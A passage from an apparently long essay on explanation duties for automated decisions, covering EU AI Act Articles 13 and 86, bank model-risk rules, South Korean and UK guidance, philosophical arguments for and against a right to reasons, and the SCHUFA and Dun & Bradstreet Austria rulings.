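The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and it risks a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Our bank therefore couldn't use it, because estimating someone's creditworthiness from her personal data is profiling. The Canadian insurance model would be a harder case. A provider might call its triage "preparatory", but the triage determines which files no officer will look at. The provider would also have to show that sorting claims by their likely outcome doesn't amount to profiling the claimants.

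None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force a week earlier and postponed them, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 6 and 13 (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Nobody will have practical evidence on how well Article 13 works until 2028 at the earliest.

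### Banks that must understand their own models

Financial supervisors want banks to understand the models they rely on, because a bad model can lose money or threaten the bank itself. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out an approach that others have followed. A bank keeps a list of its models, judges how much depends on each, and checks the important ones more rigorously. Explanation is one part of those checks, alongside testing and independent review.

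Starting in May 2027, Guideline E-23 from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions will require banks and insurers to rate each model's risk and match the intensity of their controls to that rating. The rating can reflect the model's purpose, complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. A Canadian bank will therefore rate its loan model under E-23, while a benefits office rates its own model with the government questionnaire. The two could reach different results for equally serious refusals because the bank also has to consider its own losses.

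The Hong Kong Monetary Authority applied the idea to explainability itself in its 2019 AI principles, under which banks should ensure a level of explainability that suits how material the application is. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had published principles a year earlier that focus more on the customer. On request, people should get a clear explanation of what data a firm used to decide about them and how the data affected the decision. In November 2025, the Singapore authority proposed guidelines under which firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and set their controls accordingly.

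Under these rules, complexity raises a model's rating, and so the amount of explanation the supervisor expects, but it also makes the explanation harder to produce. A bank might therefore be least able to explain its most important model. In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors around the world, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept a complex model with limited explainability if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank manages the risks properly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest tighter limits, such as restricting complex models to certain types of loans or setting a minimum capital requirement that applies whatever the model calculates.

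A graded rule would require the deepest explanation where the stakes are highest. Under existing rules, however, if a bank cannot provide a deeper explanation, the supervisor limits the damage the model can do, for example with a capital floor. The floor protects depositors and the financial system but does little for an applicant whom the model wrongly refused.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

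South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the European approach but involves affected people directly. Its category of "high-impact" AI covers areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. A company that offers high-impact AI must plan how it will explain the system's final result, the main criteria behind that result and the training data. People affected by AI can seek a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles. Both provisions apply only as far as is technically feasible, so a company may have less to explain if its model is very opaque than if it is simple. A company must determine for itself whether its system is high-impact, but it can ask the science ministry to confirm.

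Guidance from the UK's ICO and the Alan Turing Institute lists five factors to consider when fitting an explanation to its setting: the sector, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency of the decision, and the audience. These factors affect what an organisation should explain first. When a decision is urgent, for example, the guidance suggests starting with the system's safety and performance and the decision's consequences for the person, while the reasoning behind the result can come later.

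The two bodies had also put several scenarios to citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard evidence and discussed it. The jurors tended to care more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, where they cared more about accuracy. A wrong diagnosis can kill, so stakes alone cannot account for these preferences. One likely reason is that a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to challenge the decision or do better next time, while a patient with a suspected stroke mostly needs the diagnosis to be right.

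UK law has changed since this guidance was published. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes how a new regime for automated decisions replaced the old Article 22 of the UK's data protection law on 5 February 2026 and gave organisations more freedom to automate. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the ICO still treats explainability as a legal requirement in its guidance on the new regime.

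### What rises with the risk, and who sets it

These rules all refer to risk or impact, but they attach different things to it.

| Rules | What changes as risk rises | Main reader | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Content and audience, in two steps | Refused client | The department, with a fixed questionnaire |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Whether the duty exists | Deployer | Legislators, subject to the provider's use of Article 6(3) |
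| Financial supervisors | Depth of internal understanding and checks | The firm and its supervisor | The firm, under supervision |
| South Korea's act | Mainly whether the company must plan for explanations | Affected person and user | Legislators by area; the company applies the test |
| ICO guidance | Content and timing, by context | Mainly the affected person | The organisation |

Only the financial rules come close to scaling explanation continuously with risk, and they direct it mostly to insiders. Rules on explanations for affected people usually set a threshold or something close to one. Canada switches from a general explanation to an individual one at a single risk level. The EU and South Korea limit the duty to certain uses. US credit law doesn't vary the duty with the size of the loan.

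A practical reason for this is that a department or an auditor can check whether a client was sent an individual letter. It is much harder to tell whether a Level IV letter is 20% deeper than a Level III letter, especially when nobody has settled what "meaningful" means. A rule with many steps would need a measure of depth, and none of these systems has one.

Ratings raise a similar problem, because in every one of these designs the organisation that would have to provide the explanation makes at least part of the judgement about whether it must. Legislators can limit that discretion by naming specific uses, as the EU did with credit scoring, and Canada limits it by fixing the questions and publishing the answers. Much discretion can remain even then. In the insurance assessments, one answer about public scrutiny could decide whether claimants got individual reasons, although the form was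 published and its weights were fixed.

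## The case for an equal right to reasons

Under Canada's directive, a claimant whose case falls at Level I gets no individual reasons, because the department expects a mistake to do her little harm. Defenders of an equal right to reasons think expected harm is the wrong test. They argue that an organisation with power over people owes them reasons because they can understand a decision and respond to it, and that a small loss doesn't justify a worse explanation. They can still accept a threshold below which no reasons are owed, as with film recommendations, but above it everyone would have a claim to the same depth of explanation.

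Two invented cases show how an equal right to reasons differs from a graded rule. A phone company's model turns down a customer for a contract worth €10 a month. The company gives no reason, and she signs up with a competitor the next day. A hospital's model ranks a patient too low for a liver transplant, and he will probably die. His doctors show him the data, the formula and every step of the calculation, all of it correct. If people have a claim to reasons because of their standing, only she has a grievance, even though he has lost far more.

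### Speaking up for yourself

The most detailed argument for a right comes from Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Her argument has five steps:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. To justify one, we have to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject its costs.
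2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, adapt to them and get mistakes corrected.
3. Secret or complicated rules threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
5. Organisations can provide them at a tolerable cost.

The second step applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These institutions can be private if they distribute goods that matter to justice, so a bank probably qualifies, but a phone company with several competitors may not.

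Vredenburgh defends the fourth step with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. He had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal regulator. The family had evidence but no explanation when they did this. Vredenburgh denies that this shows evidence is enough, because most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. A job applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used it as a stand-in for trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. She needs to know the reason behind the rule to see that something is wrong.

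To keep costs down, Vredenburgh asks for less than many people would expect from a right to explanation. Organisations would have to describe their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and provide experts who help people use this information free of charge, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. Organisations would not usually have to reconstruct how they reached a particular decision.

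Her best evidence that this can work is an Australian system that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would assign her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and might demand money back. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without an individual explanation. But the error there was in the rule, and a general description would not have helped our loan applicant discover her flatmate's missed payment.

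### What the decision-maker owes

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant start from the duties of decision-makers. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in how they handle evidence and in how they act on it, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. Such violations count heavily against opaque systems. Their discussion of evidence covers accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and the use of evidence that is morally off limits.

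Opacity could lead to a violation in our running example. If the loan officer sees only a score of 54, she can't properly weigh what she knows about the applicant's parental leave. A letter to the applicant would not solve this problem, because the officer is the one who needs the explanation.

This argument therefore supports a right to proper treatment more directly than a right to reasons. If the officer understood the score and weighed everything she knew, the bank may have met its main duty before it gave the applicant any reasons. The applicant still needs some way to find out whether it did, but we need an argument about accountability to justify that.

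### Power that citizens can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) starts from the premise that any power of some people over others needs a defence, because it conflicts with their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves together. Good results are not enough. When the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, that person must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide. Lazar then argues that power cannot meet these standards in secret, because the people who authorise it must be able to determine that it meets them. They can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

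The step about secrecy is the least obvious. Lazar illustrates it with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose her, but she can't prove it, and Lazar thinks the attempt to give her authority has failed. The example is persuasive about who may decide, though less so for the claim that a decision loses all legitimacy when citizens know who made it but can't follow the reasoning. Lazar himself says that legitimacy comes in degrees.

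On this account, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the affected person. They must be able to explain a decision if citizens ask, but they don't have to explain every one. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to learn which rules and data a system used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a tiny change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised it. Lazar doesn't think this requires a technical explanation of a neural network. If publishing an explanation would let people game a system, the organisation can give it to elected representatives in private.

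A related argument draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which Lazar summarises roughly as acting on reasons that members of the community cannot reasonably reject. If people are free and equal, those who exercise power over them need reasons of this kind, and an organisation that cannot state its reasons cannot show that it has them. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that decision-makers must justify their systems' outputs to the people affected, and uses public reason to assess those justifications. Under a strong form of the argument, the law would bar organisations from automating decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities unless they first showed that they could explain and justify those decisions. They might do this through hearings and appeals as well as more readable models.

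### Explaining and justifying

These arguments support different requirements. Lazar separates an explanation, which describes how and why a decision came about, from a "mere justification", which shows only that the decision was permissible. An organisation can provide either without the other.

Suppose the hospital's model predicts how many years of life each patient would gain from a new liver, and the hospital favours the patients with the highest predictions. The calculation completely explains the patient's low rank, but it doesn't justify giving years gained more weight than urgency or time on the waiting list, which may be what he most wants to dispute. The phone company has the opposite problem if it reviews the refusal afterwards and finds that the customer owes money to two other networks. Those debts might justify turning her down, but they don't explain the refusal if the model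 had no information about them.

Feature attributions fall short of the justification that the *Vavilov* judgment required, and *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* gives a philosophical account of why. One way to give someone's reasons is to show why the decision seemed good from their point of view, which assumes that they have recognisable concerns and beliefs. A black-box model doesn't meet this condition, so the paper treats the output of explanation methods as causal explanations. Readers who mistake a cause of the refusal for the bank's reason may trust the system too much.

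Muralidharan and Savulescu conclude that justification matters more than transparency, because a justifiable algorithm better serves people who want to avoid bad outcomes or challenge a decision, and gives them more reason for trust. Their view is plausible for the patient, who can challenge the hospital's priorities without understanding the model. Lazar objects that a justification leaves out how a decision was reached and whether the right person made it. He adds that people may need explanations most when a decision has no justification.

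Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, offer a way to combine the two. Organisations would explain an algorithm as a product built for a purpose, by stating its goal, a measure of how well it achieves that goal, and the evidence for its performance. The hospital would have to announce that it aims to maximise years of life and report how accurate its predictions are. The patient could then challenge the goal or the evidence, but he would still need his own data to find a mistake in his case.

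Language models have made justifications easy to produce. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes how one AI system could recommend a result by matching a case to similar past ones while another wrote the reasons, leaving an overworked official to approve both. The article considers whether thinking is a duty that officials may not delegate. If it is, well-written reasons alone do not fulfil it. The affected person might receive a good justification even though nobody had considered her case, which is the failure that concerns Behrends and colleagues.

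### Doubts about the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases. They consider three versions: a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what its supporters want.

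The charges that a right is superfluous or second best target Vredenburgh's fourth step. Sceptics argue that if audits and better testing prevent more unfair decisions, organisations should spend their money on those. Vredenburgh replies that non-experts often can't recognise unfairness from the evidence alone. But she concedes quite a lot to the sceptics by accepting that regulators find discrimination mainly through statistical patterns, and that it can make sense to demand an explanation only once a pattern appears. She and Lazar can both reply to the charge of impossibility that they ask for rules, reasons and procedures, which an organisation can describe even if nobody can read its model.

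Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The flatmate's missed payment looks like one of them. No audit of the model would find the error, because the model worked correctly on false data. Even so, a copy of her file would be enough if the model had only three inputs. With several hundred, she would need an explanation to know which ones had mattered.

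Rarity alone also doesn't rule out a right. Most people will never face wrongful imprisonment, but they still have a right against it. Rarity does matter for Vredenburgh's version, because she requires that the interest be widespread and the burden tolerable. Philosophical argument alone can't establish how often explanations expose errors that nothing else would catch.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar choices in social and natural science policy. Vredenburgh can answer this fairly easily, because her argument applies to any opaque institution that people can't avoid, whether or not it uses software.

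### Are people any easier to explain?

Critics of explanation duties often point out that human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may sincerely say that an applicant "seemed unreliable" without knowing what gave her that impression. If we accept such decisions from people, it seems unfair to demand more from a model. The objection targets the premise that legitimate power requires explanations, since human officials would also fail that test. In answering it, Lazar cites work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who ask whether critics of AI apply a double standard.

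Lazar replies that institutions don't need access to anyone's private motives to explain their decisions. A benefits office can show which procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and whether it treated similar claimants alike, and an organisation that uses AI could do the same. This reply defeats the objection for his kind of explanation. It doesn't help someone who demands a faithful account of the model's inner workings, but people can't give such an account of their own thinking either.

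*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that even when doctors can't report their own reasons, other people can often understand their decisions from what they know about the social norms behind them. According to the paper, there is no obvious reason to prefer an explanation that someone gives us to one that we find ourselves. We have less background knowledge to draw on when we try to understand a neural network.

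Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), go further and defend the double standard. They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms must meet higher standards of transparency than people, and they see consequences for areas such as automated transport. Lazar's example of COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to inform decisions about pre-trial detention, suggests one reason to agree. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which no single judge can do, by telling engineers to favour one understanding of fairness over another. But that reach is a reason to ask more of anyone whose choices affect so many people, so it supports a graded rule at least as much as a special rule for machines.

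Treating humans and machines equally also doesn't establish how much either should explain. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that AI should explain itself where a human would have to. Under that rule, the phone customer would get no explanation if the company's sales staff never had to give reasons.

### A flat duty, a threshold or a growing one

The arguments for an equal right to reasons give surprisingly little support to the customer's claim in the phone contract case. This should be the strongest case for such a right, because her claim could rest only on her standing, not on harm.

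| Argument | Phone customer, given no reasons | Transplant patient, given a full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy | Probably no claim, since little is at stake and she has alternatives | Satisfied if he also gets the reasons for the rule and can appeal |
| Due consideration | Wronged only if the company handled her case badly | Still wronged if nobody weighed his circumstances properly |
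| Legitimate power | Weak individual claim; citizens may have one if the system affects millions | Citizens also need to know who chose the rule and whether it is applied evenly |
| Public reason | Depends on whether selling phone contracts counts as power over her | Wronged if he could reasonably reject the hospital's priorities |

The customer's best argument is that the refusal might not be trivial. If it came from an error in her credit file, the same error could later lead a lender to refuse her a mortgage, and a short statement of reasons now would warn her. But this argument depends on future harm, so it still bases her claim to an explanation on the stakes.

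Someone who wants a flat duty above a threshold could also draw on Vredenburgh, who determines what an explanation should contain by asking what would enable people to speak up for themselves. How much detail this takes depends on how complicated the rule is, and need not depend on the size of the loss. If the hospital uses a short points formula and the phone company uses a neural network with hundreds of inputs, the phone customer might need the longer explanation. Everyone would get enough detail to understand and contest the decision, but a greater loss would not by itself entitle anyone to more.

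The difficulty for this argument is the cost of explanations. Vredenburgh's first step requires that nobody could reasonably reject the burden of explaining, but a phone company could reasonably object to a €50 explanation of a decision about a €10 contract, while a hospital could hardly make the same objection when a life is at stake. Once costs count, the depth that people can demand tends to rise with what they stand to lose, as in the cost-benefit argument for graded rules.

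Vredenburgh writes that the right to an explanation doesn't apply when the stakes are low. Above that threshold, the duty to explain grows. When a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough. She would also require more personal explanations of loan refusals in a society where poorer people depend on credit for their education, and less personal ones where banks must use several different scoring models.

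Lazar's standards also relax when the stakes are low. He adds that the stakes help determine whether an organisation should explain individual decisions or only the whole system. For example, a platform's choice to promote or bury one person's post may matter little, while the same system has a decisive effect on public debate. Even due consideration seems to grow with the stakes, since a doctor who gave a cold as much thought as a tumour would neglect other patients.

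Many patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain, which might seem to weaken the case for requiring explanations. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. Lazar thinks patients' preference depends on three conditions: trials can test the treatment, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same result. The last condition holds less well for the transplant, because the hospital has to choose between patients. Two equally grave medical decisions can therefore call for different depths of explanation.

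An equal right to reasons is easiest to defend as a minimum. Every affected person above the threshold could be entitled to the rule, the main reason for it and a way to object, and people who face graver losses could be entitled to more. A duty to give everyone above the threshold the same explanation needs a different defence. One practical defence is that organisations couldn't then avoid explaining by understating the stakes. That is a good reason to write a threshold into law, but it is based on the weaknesses of systems for rating stakes, not on a person's standing.

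## The right to explanation in European Union law

In a real case resembling that of the invented phone customer, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract at €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a bad risk. Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court. Its ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled a debate lawyers had been having for nearly a decade over whether EU data protection law gives people any right to an explanation.

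### A word in the preamble

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.

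Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to tell people that it does and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person directly, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person requests the information.

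None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. The phrase appears only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

The GDPR sets one threshold and no levels above it. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that crosses it, and doesn't distinguish between large and small loans.

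### Nine years of argument

Goodman and Flaxman began the dispute in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They expected the new law to create such a right, and thought any adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. Someone applying for a loan could then find out whether the model was less likely to approve minority applicants.

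Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). Earlier drafts of the regulation had listed an explanation among the binding safeguards, and the final text moved it to the preamble, which looks deliberate. The three also argued that the information required by Articles 13 and 14 can only describe the system in general, because an organisation has to provide it when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything. Article 15 uses the same words, so they concluded that it has the same meaning. On this reading, our loan applicant would be entitled to something like the bank's general letter about how it scores people, but not to the reasons for her own refusal.

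Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should be judged by whether it helps her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone can neatly separate the system from the decision. If the bank publishes its three-input formula, an applicant who knows her own income, debt and payment record can work out her 54 points. That argument is weaker for a neural network, because she could not run the calculation even if the bank gave her all the weights.

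Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), thought it more important to ask whether the right would do much good. They argued that most people lack the time and expertise to police the organisations that score them, and that a right that depends on their efforts can give a false impression of control. They expected more from duties that bind organisations directly, such as impact assessments and certification. Karlan and Kugelberg later made a similar case against the right.

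National courts also tended to read the right narrowly. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an appeal court in Amsterdam held that a company had to disclose only the weights its system used across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice had to decide who owed an explanation before it could say what one must contain. SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the details, it gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the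 decisions.

If that last point was right, OQ had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but, by its own account, had decided nothing, so it had no duty to explain. The lender had made a decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the client "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating such a score as only a preparatory step would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

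As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the conclusion depends on a finding of fact about how lenders use the score. If a lender treated the score as one factor among several, the scoring company might owe no explanation. An applicant usually can't tell how much weight the lender gave the score, so she may not know whether she has a right to an explanation until a court has examined the lender's practice.

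The ruling could matter well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner discussed the consequences for AI on the day of the judgment, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for a decision. The ruling's reasoning could also apply to our loan officer. If she signs almost every refusal that the model recommends, the bank will find it hard to claim that she makes the decision, although the Court ruled only on scores from an outside agency. Under Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, a department could lower its risk score by answering that its system only supported an officer.

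The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, even though it is worded as a right. An organisation that automates a significant decision without one of the three permitted grounds breaks the law, even if the affected person does not object and the organisation explains the decision very well.

### What the company has to explain

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the credit check, to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. There were also strong signs that its account was wrong. The score it sent her indicated a very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

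When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already told her enough. It had told her nothing new since losing the case. CK challenged that decision before Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
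- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor; and
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list, but held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result in their own case. The organisation has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It can't do this merely by sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

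The Court reached this result in much the same way as Selbst and Powles. It noted that "meaningful" has different shades of meaning in the EU's languages, closer to "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Polish, and decided that the information has to be all of these. It then reasoned that people need the information mainly to state their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court found a right to explanation in Article 15 with help from the recital that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had considered too weak to create one.

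Under the judgment, an explanation must let the affected person understand which of her data the organisation used. The organisation can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

Under this standard, our bank could write that it had used the applicant's income, debt and payment record, that missed payments count heavily against people, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £36,000. The letter would be specific but far from complete, and it would be faithful if the bank had rerun the model. The bank could send the same letter if it used a neural network, but it would be harder to state the "principles actually applied", because a LIME formula only approximates them.

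That phrase is probably the most demanding part of the judgment. It rules out an account that merely sounds right, like the letter that blamed the applicant's short time in her job. But the Court did not give people a way to detect such a letter. CK's expert had tried to offer one through the formula and the list of other people's scores. The Court pointed instead to the ordinary right to see one's own data, which would reveal the flatmate's missed payment but not a false description of the model. It did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it had sent CK differed from the one used against her, if the Vienna court confirmed that they differed. CK could ask for this only because she happened to have two contradictory results. For most people, a regulator would have to check, and the GDPR gives regulators access to all the information they need to do so.

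### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy. In CK's case, Austrian law supported the company because it generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

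The company therefore no longer makes the final decision about whether to disclose its secrets. The arrangement is burdensome, though, because someone has to examine each dispute individually, and the affected person may have to argue for access to material she has not seen. The ban on sending people an algorithm without an explanation should prevent many of these disputes, since a company that has to describe its reasoning in a few plain sentences will seldom need to reveal its weights.

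### What ten euros implies

For decisions within Article 22, EU data protection law is a threshold rule: the duty to explain applies once a decision qualifies and does not grow with the stakes. The judgment mentions the monthly price of CK's contract in the facts and in its account of the Vienna court's doubts about what Dun & Bradstreet had told her, but the price plays no part in the reasoning. The Court never asked whether a €10-a-month contract justified the cost of an explanation, and nothing in its answer suggests that someone refused a mortgage would be owed a deeper explanation.

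The judgment does not show that every €10 decision crosses the threshold. The Vienna court assumed in its questions that Article 22 applied, so the Court of Justice did not have to consider whether losing such a contract affects a person significantly. A company could still argue in another case that it doesn't. The size of the loss might also matter when a court weighs a trade secret against the affected person's interests. That weighing has to be proportionate, so a judge might well order fuller disclosure for someone who has lost a house.

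A cost-benefit version of the graded rule would probably have denied CK an explanation. In the earlier illustration, 5% of decisions were wrong, and explanations costing €5 each led to the correction of a fifth of the errors. Even if we count a full year of the contract, €120, as the harm, the expected benefit of explaining is 0.05 × 0.2 × €120, or €1.20, which is less than the €5 cost. But CK had good grounds to suspect a mistake. If the chance of one was 50% in her case, the benefit rises to €12 and the explanation is worth giving. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' three conditions take such grounds into account, while a rule based only on the size of the harm would not.

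Article 15 also keeps costs down because organisations have to answer only the people who ask. Asking takes some effort, so people will tend to do it when a decision matters to them or looks wrong. The affected person, who knows most about her own loss, therefore does some of the sorting that Canada leaves to the department. But people with little time or confidence may not ask, even when they have lost a great deal.

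### Enforcement and a proposed change

More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the judgment of February 2025, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would go through this for a phone contract alone. Her case has made the law clearer for others, but its length supports Edwards and Veale's doubts about a remedy that relies on individuals.

Regulators can act faster. In 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically rejected a customer's credit card application and gave him only general information about its scoring when he asked why. The customer had a good credit record and a high income. Górski describes the Berlin authority as the first to require a justification when an organisation automates a decision.

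In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would recast the article as a list of cases in which organisations may automate significant decisions. It would also make clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. These changes mainly concern when organisations may automate, and do little to change what they have to explain afterwards. The European Union adopted a regulation from the same package in July 2026, but it amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery, not the GDPR.

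### Borrowers

The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives people who apply for consumer credit a second source of rights. Under Article 18(8), they can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision.

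As Górski notes, the directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR. The assessment need only have involved automated processing of personal data. A borrower doesn't have to prove that the lender relied strongly on a score, so our loan officer's part in the decision would not weaken the applicant's claim.

The directive also contains a graded rule, but it covers the information a lender uses rather than the explanation it gives. Under Article 18(3), that information must be "necessary and proportionate to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit". A lender may therefore investigate a €50,000 loan more thoroughly than a €500 one, but both borrowers have the same right to an explanation of what it found. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, so mortgage applicants can't use this right, although they usually have more to lose.

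### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to explanation, which lawmakers added late in the drafting. Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used in hiring or public benefits. The article covers many cases in which a human makes the final choice, because the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. The affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

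This kind of explanation differs from the one in CK's case. An employer might answer that its software had ranked the applicant 40th of 200, and that a manager had read the top 50 applications and rejected hers for lack of experience. This describes the software's role and the main reason for the decision, but not why the software ranked her 40th. If the employer bought the software from someone else, it may not know why.

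Article 86 also excludes systems that control critical infrastructure. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can create exceptions, and the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

Górski concludes from this last limit that Article 86 has no role in credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. That seems correct for ordinary consumer loans but may not be for mortgages. If a loan officer weighed a mortgage applicant's score against other evidence, the applicant probably can't use the GDPR right either, and Article 86 could be her only remaining right to an explanation.

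| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with legal or similarly significant effects | Creditworthiness assessments for consumer credit | Those with such effects, in most Annex III uses |
| Role of automation | Software decides alone, or a client draws strongly on its score | Any automated processing of personal data | A high-risk system's output is a basis for the decision |
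| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied | Logic, risks, significance and effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| More depth for higher stakes? | No | No | No |

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

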